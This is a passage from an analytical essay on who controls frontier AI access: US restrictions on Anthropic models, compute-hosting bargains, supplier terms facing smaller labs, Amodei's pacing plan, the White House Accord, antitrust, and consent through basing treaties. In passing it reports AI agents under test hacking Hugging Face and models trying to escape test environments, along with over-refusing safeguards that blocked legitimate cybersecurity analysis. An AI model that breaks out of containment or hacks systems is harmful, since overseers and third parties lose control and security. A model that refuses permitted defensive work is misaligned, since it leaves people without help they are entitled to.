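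Customers' losses depended on how much they needed the newest model. Anthropic's other Claude models kept working throughout, so *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3*, published by Information Matters, overstates the damage when it claims that a British hospital, law firm or bank that relied on Claude lost the service until July. A hospital that used Fable 5 to summarise records could probably have switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 with little harm. A foreign security team that used Mythos 5 to search for weaknesses had no equal substitute, since Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at that work than any other model.

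Switching still took some effort. The National Law Review advised companies to find every tool that might call the two models, including through other firms' software, and to disable or redirect it. After moving to another model, they would also have to check that their own rules and their promises to customers allowed the change. The review did not report how many companies followed this advice.

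Foreign governments had no part in either decision. Anthropic says its staff worked with US officials and partners such as Amazon to resolve the matter. Information Matters points out that Britain had no right to be notified and nowhere to appeal. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said it showed why the European Union needed its own AI.

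The cut-off also changed the rules for later models. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless requests more often. The company promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and faster warnings about misuse. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. None of Anthropic's commitments gives foreign customers notice or a right to object.

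OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Both episodes followed an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary system for developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release. Officials may also help choose which partners get a model next. The order requires no licence, but as Information Matters observes, a developer deciding whether to volunteer knows that the same government controls exports.

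A host state could not have solved this problem by negotiating harder with Anthropic, because the American government made the decision and no clause in Anthropic's contract could have bound that government to let Fable 5 keep running. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law forbids, so someone who thinks agreement without force or fraud is enough would correctly say that customers had accepted this risk, but they had no such agreement with the American government.

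A developer may apply the same rule to every government and still find it far easier to enforce against a weak foreign state than against its home government. Earlier in 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. When Northgate placed similar restrictions on Talvia's border police, the ministry had no comparable way to punish the company and could only protest.

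Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, but Bove notes that it relies heavily on federal contracts and was preparing a public share offering that an open conflict with the administration could have disrupted. It was not wholly dependent on the government, since it refused the Pentagon's demand and, according to Politico, resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But it complied with the June order within hours. A host state that signs with such a company can rely on its service only as long as the company's home government allows it.

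### Other sources of models and computing power

A country that fears another cut-off can run an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. No foreign government can switch off a copy that Talvia runs on its own machines.

These models are becoming a serious alternative. The Indian Express notes that Chinese ones have gained rapidly on the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, although The Korea Times reports that China still trails the United States in the most advanced capabilities. Most hospitals and ministries could probably manage with a model somewhat behind the newest, but a team defending a power grid might not if its attackers have the newest one.

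Talvia's share of the computing power is in a building that Northgate runs, under Northgate's contract. If Northgate suspended the interior ministry, the ministry would need other chips to run a downloaded model. Open-weight models therefore protect a country best if it also controls at least a little computing power.

Most of the best open-weight models come from China. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Such limits would be hard to apply to copies that people abroad have already downloaded, but they might prevent a country from getting the next version, leaving it with a working model that slowly fell behind.

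China offers other countries funding as well as models. The research group AidData found that it had given official grants or loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, The Korea Times reports. But the best chips are still American. In early 2025, researchers at CSIS judged that the United States could offer chips, models and cloud services together on a scale China could not match.

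A second supplier can help a country even if the country never switches. American officials hoped that access to chips would draw undecided countries away from China, and they had less reason to make generous offers to a country with no Chinese alternative. Two unreliable suppliers are also safer than one, unless both cut the country off at once. The draft letter would have removed much of this advantage by making countries give up one group to stay in the other.

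Middle powers could also develop technology together. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that Britain cannot match American or Chinese computing power and should not try. It recommends building enough capacity at home to run AI models for critical purposes and putting some of the surplus towards technology shared with other middle powers. Running models at home is a realistic aim because training a frontier model takes far more computing than running one for a hospital. If allies adopted common standards, they could also buy together and change suppliers more easily.

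Britain's current project is more modest. The government wants to pay about £214 million for a broker to combine capacity from several cloud companies for researchers and others. Information Matters points out that most of the likely providers are American. Buying in bulk may get Britain better prices, but it would not have kept Fable 5 available in June.

New capacity is also hard to find. The property company CBRE found that data-centre supply in the sixteen largest markets grew by a quarter in the year to early 2026, reaching 16 gigawatts, according to Information Matters. Demand grew faster, and the vacancy rate fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percent. In London the main obstacle is electricity. A country that decides today to stop using foreign data centres may still depend on them for years.

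A data centre's location is a poor guide to who controls it. Just over half of the world's data centres are outside the United States, but many of those contain American chips, and American companies run some of them. American export rules can also apply to them. In November 2026, according to The Standard, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. Similarly, Northgate would run a data centre located in Talvia, and Northgate's home government could decide who used its chips.

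### What countries can offer in return

A compute-hosting country's bargaining power depends partly on how much more a developer would earn by building there than in its next-best location. Suppose Northgate would make $300 million more in Talvia than anywhere else. Talvia could then insist on an arbitrator and a limit on amendments if the two together cost Northgate less than that. If they cost $400 million, Northgate would do better to go elsewhere.

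That margin can disappear quickly. Before the war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the Emirates and two years in the United States, according to a model that Just Security describes. Iranian attacks then hit data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates, and Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July. Under the model, if projects are delayed by six months, construction costs excluding computing equipment rise by 10 percent, and war insurance costs 0.5 percent of the investment each year, returns in the Emirates are likely to fall below those in the United States.

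The July rule came during that war, when cheap energy and fast construction had become weaker reasons to build in the Emirates. The country's money and political support still mattered. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was one of the first four funders of OpenAI's Stargate project in the United States, so OpenAI depended on Emirati capital while the Emirates depended on American chips. MGX can also invest elsewhere. It has put more money into a Paris data centre whose main customer is Mistral, a French developer, which Just Security interprets as interest in options outside the American and Chinese systems.

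Talvia's land and electricity are less mobile. They also give it less bargaining power if several neighbours have them too, and the balance may shift again once the data centre is finished.

Minerals are a possible exception, because chips cannot be made without some of them and few countries supply them. China has used this power in its tariff dispute with the United States by restricting supplies. The Standard cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 percent. Kazakhstan's large reserves help explain why Washington welcomed it into Pax Silica and why officials were alarmed when it joined WAICO. But China's power comes largely from refining, and a country that mines ore but cannot refine it may still have to send it to China before an American chipmaker can use it.

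A government can easily offer land, but other people may be living on it. In the Philippines, plans for a Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields drew tens of thousands of protesters in November, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). The government may gain influence in Washington by providing the site, while the people nearby bear much of the burden.

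## How much choice smaller AI labs have

A smaller lab usually has only its fees to offer a larger developer, whereas a government can offer land, minerals or investment. The lab's supplier may also be its competitor. Larger developers affect the lab through the contracts under which it uses their models and the safety standards they propose for the whole industry. A lab that dislikes its contract can sometimes change suppliers, but this will not help if it objects to a standard that every supplier follows.

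### Contracts with a supplier that is also a rival

In 2025, Google's Gemini terms, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts, restricted customers from developing competing models. These bans also limit what a lab may do with a model's answers. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the customer owns the answers it gets and may publish or sell them, but may not train a competing model on them. Developers mainly want to prevent distillation, in which a lab trains a cheap model to imitate an expensive one. They have a reasonable case, because few companies would pay to develop a frontier model that anyone could copy for a small fraction of the cost.

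Anthropic's ban on building competing products is harder to defend, because it covers more each time Anthropic enters a new business. Suppose a Talvian start-up uses Northgate's model to build an assistant for hospital records, under a similar ban. Northgate sells no such product when they sign the contract. Two years later it launches its own records assistant, and the start-up may now be in breach even though the contract hasn't changed.

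A small customer would struggle to find a supplier that needs its consent to change the terms. Equitable Growth's *Terms and conditions for generative AI users outline a new legal framework* describes a study by the law professors John Newman and Andres Sawicki, who reviewed 100 sets of terms for generative AI products. In 96 percent of them, the provider could change the terms without the user's consent, and 42 percent did not require the provider to give meaningful notice of changes. In about 70 percent, users agreed to pay if their use of the product led to copyright claims against the provider. These were standard terms for users, so a lab that spends millions of dollars a year may be able to negotiate better ones.

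### When the supplier stops selling

Windsurf, a start-up that made a coding tool, relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. In early June its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other companies that hosted Claude, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount.

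According to press reports, OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for customers who would keep working with the company. The purchase collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of Windsurf and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

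Windsurf could not have kept its access by following Anthropic's rules more carefully, because Anthropic objected to Windsurf's likely buyer. A start-up in that position has to consider its supplier's wishes before it decides whom to sell itself to, which is the kind of dependence that Pettit calls domination. The very short notice also made Windsurf's alternative worse than it had to be. Gemini was a good model, but customers who had chosen Windsurf to use Claude had a reason to leave. Still, Anthropic was entitled to choose its customers, and it had a plausible reason not to supply a company that its main rival was about to own, so someone who thinks agreement without force or fraud is enough would see nothing wrong here.

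Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. It said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for those purposes. OpenAI lost very little because it had excellent models of its own, but a start-up that had built its only product on Claude could go out of business if Anthropic enforced the same terms against it.

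Usage rules can also leave a smaller company without help when it needs it. In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Anthropic had good reason to worry about people using its model Claude to plan attacks like this. But according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Claude's safeguards block many questions about cybersecurity, so Hugging Face could not use it to analyse the attack. It used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

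### Amodei's plan and the proposals for law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the Hugging Face attack with a plan for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei argued that developers had to slow down so that safety work could keep up, because AI was doing more and more of the work of building better AI. The plan had three steps:

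1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
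3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow. But Amodei did not want to rely on companies volunteering. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, the essay called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

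*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises them, companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, and accept embedded evaluators. A government agency could block models that failed the tests. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and they could not advance further until they met safety thresholds.

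Amodei did not ask for his proposal to replace other law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law, that compliance should not protect companies from lawsuits, and that nobody should trust self-regulation by big technology companies as a complete solution.

Anthropic had already given a few congressional offices its own draft bill, which was less demanding than the November essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the bill in a statement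 that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said policymakers had asked what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the company would revise the part on state law.

Politicians had been more open with an earlier proposal. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan invited comments from start-ups as well as frontier labs when they published a draft AI law in June 2026. The invitation did not guarantee start-ups any influence, but they could at least read the text before it was final.

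### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between Amodei's two essays, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea and circulated the first draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials then helped to shape it.

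The signatories promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and to make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator is to assess them independently, and a board committee is to receive reports from both. The companies also agreed to meet to "establish standards and best practices", and accepted that governments might later turn the four layers into law.

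AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It had no penalties and at first no deadlines. In December the companies accepted some deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

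There is no public sign that any smaller lab helped draft the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and the heads of AMD and Palantir among those who attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft could decline a text it did not like and still meet the president. Small labs were also free not to sign, since nobody asked them to, but they had no chance to suggest changes.

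The Accord's wording nevertheless extends beyond the six. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that the signatories addressed the responsibilities of "every company" and referred to firms that deploy frontier models as well as those that train them. Far more firms deploy such models than train them. Companies that did not sign the Accord have no obligations under it, but they could still have to comply if lawmakers copied the four steps or a supplier put them in its contracts. Baker Botts expects the safety practices in Anthropic's bill to influence contracts in much the same way. A Talvian start-up might need an external auditor because Northgate required one, even if the law exempted small companies.

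In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six existing forms of AI governance, including frontier labs' voluntary commitments, partly by asking whether the people they affect can challenge, review and override decisions. Across the six, legitimacy and freedom from domination were strained more consistently than the ability to correct AI systems. These are one person's ratings of six cases, made without the Accord in mind. But from a smaller lab's point of view, the Accord would do badly on Rost's question, because it gives outsiders no way to contest the standards the signatories set.

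### Why the leaders might write good standards

The leading developers know things that others don't because they have the most capable models and see failures first. Some of the most worrying failures have happened during internal tests that nobody outside could observe. A small lab that builds customer-service software has little experience of a model trying to break out of a test environment. If its engineers and OpenAI's disagreed about how to contain such a model, we should probably listen to OpenAI's.

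Leaders can also test a standard on themselves before anyone has to follow it. Besides admitting evaluators, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the November essay, Amodei described a "Race to the Top" in which good practices spread through competition. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. A smaller lab affected in this way is still free to copy Anthropic, do something better or accept that some applicants will go elsewhere.

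But a lab deserves less credit for following its own rule first if the rule is looser in practice. Mowshowitz observes that the labs have let evaluators in without showing them everything an employee would see, because full access is expensive and would expose trade secrets. Anthropic's expertise about danger also doesn't mean it knows how much a company with thirty employees can afford. The leading labs' knowledge is a strong reason to involve them in writing standards, but a weaker reason to exclude everyone else.

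### How a safety rule can burden rivals

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. Suppose a compulsory evaluation costs every AI lab $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for Northgate, which earns $10 billion, and half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. If the start-up closes or has to raise its prices, and Northgate makes an extra $50 million from the customers who leave the start-up, Northgate is $30 million better off. Unlike a price war, this strategy does not require Northgate to lose money first.

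One of their examples was coal mining, where large mechanised mines could agree to high industry-wide wages because they employed fewer miners per ton. Small mines that relied on manual labour could not afford those wages. Evaluations may affect AI labs in a similar way, since some of the work costs about the same however much the lab earns. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years as an evaluator. A smaller lab would need much less, but even a twentieth of that would be $10 million a year.

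The same article concludes that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, because established companies could spend less on training without fear that more ambitious competitors would overtake them, while new companies struggled with the cost of compliance. Amodei denies that he intends to burden smaller companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, quotes the November essay's statement that the rules Anthropic has supported apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies".

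The thresholds in the proposals mostly support Amodei. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's framework exempts developers, however large their models, unless their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or their yearly research budget for AI is above $1 billion. Hot Air objects that Anthropic's draft legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use. This objection would be serious if computing power were the only test, but a small lab that crosses the computing threshold is still exempt as long as the bill keeps the revenue or spending test.

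Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, has several levels of requirements. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual audit. Only those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, roughly five companies, would have to retain a licensed organisation for continuing assessment. A company trying to burden its smallest rivals would be unlikely to choose these rules, because the heaviest requirements fall on the largest developers.

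Some smaller labs could still have trouble. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) counts both the original training run and any later "substantial modification" towards the computing limit. A lab that heavily adapts someone else's large open-weight model might therefore have to report, depending on how regulators read the definition. A growing lab's next funding round may also bring a large new expense. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuse warns that if only three organisations were qualified to carry out assessments, a lab could run out of money while waiting to be assessed. The bill's sponsors seem to have anticipated this problem, since they would have a government auditor examine the market for assessors every year.

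Amodei's waiting period could help smaller labs. Northgate would have to wait three months before using its best model to build the next one, which would give the labs behind it time to catch up. Thresholds based on a model's abilities are less helpful, because a smaller lab would face the same restriction when its models reached that level, and would have less money to comply.

### What competitors may agree among themselves

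American antitrust law gives smaller labs some protection against standards that the leading labs set privately. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that four people who pay for AI subscriptions have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down when their leaders endorsed Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. Their lawyers argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

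The US Supreme Court said something similar in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether the society was right about safety, because antitrust law does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. An agreement to develop models more slowly looks a lot like the engineers' rule. The subscribers would still have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not amount to one. A shared method for testing models should be much easier to defend, since companies that use the same test can still compete.

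Even ordinary technical standards can exclude a rival. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was due to vote on whether its electrical code, which many local governments adopted as law, should allow plastic pipes for wiring in more buildings. Makers of steel pipe argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes, which may have been a real danger. They also recruited about 230 people who shared their financial interest to join the association and vote against the change. It lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the leading steel-pipe maker was not immune from antitrust liability merely because governments would later adopt the code.

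The Accord's signatories do not need to pack its meetings with supporters, since no other companies attend. Crowell & Moring notes that their regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. In the September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought OpenAI could start work on safety without one. If the government does grant a waiver, it could require the companies to publish their draft standards and answer comments from smaller labs, which would reduce the danger to those labs with little loss of safety.

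Antitrust law does much less to stop companies from asking for legislation. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the case behind Salop and Scheffman's coal example, the Supreme Court held that competitors may lobby officials together even if they hope to eliminate their rivals. Anthropic may therefore propose a bill that would ruin a small lab, and the lab's only protection is to persuade Congress to change it. A public hearing before a vote is therefore especially valuable to smaller labs, on the view that consent counts under certain conditions.

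### What smaller labs have asked for

Few smaller labs have said publicly what they think of the Accord or Amodei's plan, so their views on earlier rules are the best evidence available. Some wanted one national rule. In 2025, when Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws, the Canadian developer Cohere told The Verge that a federal standard was the most effective way to promote safe AI because it would be consistent and predictable (The Verge's *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*). Following one set of rules instead of fifty saves a lot of work for a company with a small legal team.

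*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by the venture capital firm a16z, makes the related argument that start-ups and open-source developers have the fewest ways to avoid the burden of state laws, since they cannot easily keep a product out of one state or pass the cost on to customers. a16z profits when start-ups do well, so it has reason to exaggerate, but Salop and Scheffman made the same point about costs for small competitors generally.

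In July 2025 the chief executive of the French lab Mistral joined other European business leaders in asking the European Union to delay parts of its AI Act. Mistral also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models that summer. These actions are consistent, because a company may want rules to arrive later and still prefer to follow them if they are coming anyway. Mistral's signature is therefore weak evidence that it liked the code, much as Mexico's or Canada's signature on NAFTA did not show whether it was glad the talks had begun.

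That code was nevertheless written very differently from the Accord. The European Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and more than a thousand participants, including small companies, could comment. Meta refused to sign and remained free to show in other ways that it complied with the law. Drafting took most of a year, which would be too slow after a dangerous incident. But the Accord's signatories could use a similar process for the standards they have promised to develop.

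### A promise like the one patent owners make

A phone maker cannot build a 4G phone without thousands of patented inventions. Before engineers settle on a standard, each invention competes with alternatives. Once an invention is part of the standard, every manufacturer needs it, and its owner could charge almost anything. Standards bodies therefore ask owners of essential patents to promise in advance to license them on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an owner refuses, the engineers can look for another technology.

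Courts can enforce the promise. Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of products that used Motorola's essential patents for video and wireless networking. Microsoft said this would come to more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 a federal judge in Seattle set a fair royalty of about $1.8 million a year. Motorola could charge for the patents, but it could not exploit Microsoft's need for them to set whatever price it wanted.

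The promise does not guarantee every customer the best deal. In *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a patent owner did not have to offer Huawei the unusually low rate it had given Samsung. The promise also does not always help direct competitors. Qualcomm licensed its essential patents to phone makers but refused to license rival chipmakers, and in 2020 a US appeals court found that this did not break antitrust law. A promise meant to protect smaller AI labs would have to include competitors explicitly.

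Northgate could promise to supply any lab that paid and met the same published safety conditions. It would refuse or suspend a customer only for stated reasons, such as a legal ban, unpaid bills or evidence of dangerous misuse. Otherwise it would have to give the customer enough notice to move, perhaps six months, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. Under that promise, Anthropic could not have cut Windsurf off in five days because of who might buy Windsurf. If Anthropic was really short of computing power, it could have reduced Windsurf's share along with everyone else's.

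The comparison with patents is imperfect, and computing power is one reason. A patent owner can license another thousand companies without using up any scarce resource, while each new customer of an AI model uses chips that someone else could have used. Misuse also matters more with AI models than with patents, so Northgate must be able to immediately stop a lab that is helping someone build a weapon, and let the arbitrator review the decision afterwards. Northgate should probably also be free to keep its ban on distillation. The start-up with the hospital records assistant needs to know that it can keep using the model when Northgate becomes a competitor, but it does not need permission to copy the model.

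The promise would fit best where a safety standard itself created the need for a technology. Suppose the Accord's signatories required every frontier model to run with a particular monitoring system, and one signatory owned that system. Smaller labs would then need it as much as phone makers need an essential patent. The other signatories would also have a reason to demand fair terms before agreeing to the standard, since they would be paying for the system too.

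No committee of engineers chooses between models such as Claude and Gemini, so nobody can ask for the promise on model access the way a standards body can. A single start-up that demanded six months' notice would probably lose the contract. A large buyer might have more success. If several governments would buy only from developers that promised fair terms to smaller labs, Northgate would lose far more by refusing than by giving a start-up time to leave.

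## Who agrees on a country's behalf

A government that bargains with a developer does so on other people's behalf. The minister who signed Talvia's contract may have understood every clause and been free to refuse, but most Talvians had probably never heard of Northgate. Its rules now affect them at the hospital, and those who live near the data centre have to put up with that too. On the conditional view, Talvia's consent counts only if the minister was entitled to bind Talvians.

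### How one signature binds a population

An estate agent can sell a house because the owner appointed the agent, set a minimum price and could dismiss the agent at any time. A minister in a democracy has similar but looser authority. Voters choose the government, the constitution limits what it may sign, and voters can later replace it. On most theories of democracy, an agreement the government signs also binds citizens who opposed it, because they had an equal say in choosing the government and can campaign to undo the agreement.

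International law requires much less. Under the Vienna Convention, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister has the authority to bind a country to a treaty simply by holding that office, even if nobody elected the government. The country can't get out of the treaty by showing that its official broke domestic rules on who may make treaties, unless the breach was obvious and the rule fundamentally important.

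The philosopher Thomas Pogge argued in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that this arrangement makes seizing power more attractive, because any group that takes over a country can borrow in its people's name and sell their natural resources, and later governments inherit the debts. But a rule that only elected governments can make binding agreements would cast doubt on every dictatorship's peace treaties and vaccine purchases, and a foreign government that wanted to escape a deal could declare the other side's elections unfair.

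One compromise is to judge an agreement more by its content when the signer's authority is weak. A ban on designing biological weapons is justified whoever signs it. A clause that lets a foreign company rewrite the rules for the police is harder to defend, because citizens reasonably disagree about policing and a dictator has no right to settle the matter for them. The same concern applies to the Emirati agreements, since Emirati citizens cannot vote out the rulers who made them.

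### What happens to base agreements when governments fall

Foreign military bases are good evidence on whether populations accept what their rulers signed. A host government gives foreign forces land and legal privileges for years, usually in return for money or protection, while people nearby put up with the noise, the accidents and some of the danger. In *Base Politics* (2005), the political scientist Alexander Cooley compared American bases in dictatorships, new democracies and settled democracies, and examined what happened to the agreements as the hosts' politics changed.

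American basing agreements with dictators were often challenged or ended after the dictators lost power. The United States lost an air base in Libya after Muammar al-Qaddafi took power in 1969, and listening posts in Iran when the shah's regime collapsed in 1979. In Thailand, Greece and South Korea, opposition leaders won elections while campaigning against the American presence, which they linked to earlier unelected governments. Spain's dictator, Francisco Franco, had accepted American bases in 1953 in return for $226 million in aid. After his death, Spanish politicians accused the United States of tacitly condoning his repression, and in the late 1980s the Socialist party refused to extend American access to Torrejón air base, near Madrid.

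Established democracies kept their basing agreements with the United States even when they disliked how it used the bases. Spain withdrew its troops from Iraq in 2004 but still let American forces support the war from Rota and Morón. Germany and Greece also opposed the invasion but allowed operations from their soil. Cooley attributes this to democratic institutions. A constitution, independent courts and an elected legislature make it harder for a government to break promises its predecessors properly made, whereas a dictator can drop a promise when it stops being useful.

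The Uzbek case supports only part of this argument. Uzbekistan's president, Islam Karimov, let the United States use the Karshi-Khanabad air base from 2001 for the war in Afghanistan. In July 2005, after the United States had backed a UN airlift of 439 Uzbek refugees to Romania, Karimov's government invoked a clause that gave the Americans 180 days to leave. This showed that Karimov was an unreliable partner, but not whether ordinary Uzbeks had accepted the base.

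Cooley's article is a policy essay that uses selected cases, so it cannot show how often agreements with dictators fail. In 2003 Turkey's elected parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish territory, which fits the theory poorly. Cooley attributes the refusal to the weak institutions of a young democracy, but if we call a democracy unsettled whenever it refuses, no refusal could count against the theory. The settled democracies in the comparison were also American allies that wanted protection, which may partly explain their reliability.

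An agreement can also last without the host country's consent. The United States still has its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, although Cuba's government has objected to it for more than sixty years. A base's survival is not evidence that the population accepts it unless the host country could realistically close it.

### The Philippine Senate's vote

Cooley also discusses the Philippines, where the United States muted its criticism of the dictator Ferdinand Marcos to protect its air base at Clark and its naval base at Subic Bay. After Marcos fell in 1986, a new constitution ended the president's power to approve foreign bases alone. According to the Philippine Senate, it allows them only under a treaty in which the Senate has concurred.

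That rule soon mattered, because the existing bases agreement was due to expire in September 1991. That June, Mount Pinatubo erupted and buried Clark in ash, and the United States decided to give up the base. On 27 August, the two governments signed a treaty letting the US Navy stay at Subic Bay for another ten years. Rappler reports that the United States offered $203 million a year, far less than the Philippine government had wanted. The American negotiator, Richard Armitage, later admitted that "we did muscle them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Overplayed Hand in Bid to Hold Onto Bases*.

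The treaty needed a two-thirds majority. Only 23 of the 24 senators could vote, because the other had become foreign secretary and led the negotiations (Ocampo 2011). Sixteen had to vote yes, so eight could block the treaty. Bulatlat reports that eight senators signed a resolution against it on 8 September and four more came out against it the next day.

Marcos's successor, President Corazon Aquino, warned that the economy would suffer badly if the Americans left, and led a march of about 100,000 supporters to the Senate. But on 16 September the senators rejected the treaty by 12 votes to 11. One of the twelve, Rene Saguisag, called it "a question of respect, not of money", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Building US-Philippine Ties On More Than Military Bases* reports.

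Aquino promised to overturn the vote in a referendum within six months. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Aquino Vows to Overturn Filipino Treaty Rejection*, American officials supported her and froze their withdrawal plans. American embassy officials and Aquino's aides leaked polls purporting to show that between 68 and 81 percent of Filipinos favoured the bases. But the Senate majority thought her proposals were unconstitutional, and she backed away from the campaign. American forces left in 1992, and the government turned the bases into economic zones.

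The leaked polls are weak evidence of public opinion because the people who leaked them wanted the treaty. If the polls were right, twelve senators overruled most of the country. Even then, the Senate had a better claim to decide than a referendum that Aquino proposed only after losing. The constitution had given senators this power before anyone knew how they would vote, so neither side could pick the procedure that suited it.

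The vote is evidence that ratification can give a poorer country a real chance to refuse, even when its own president and a much stronger ally press it to accept. It is not really an example of a new democracy repudiating a dictator's promises, because the senators let an old agreement expire and refused a new one that an elected president had negotiated. The refusal may have been easier because the Cold War was ending and the eruption had already closed Clark.

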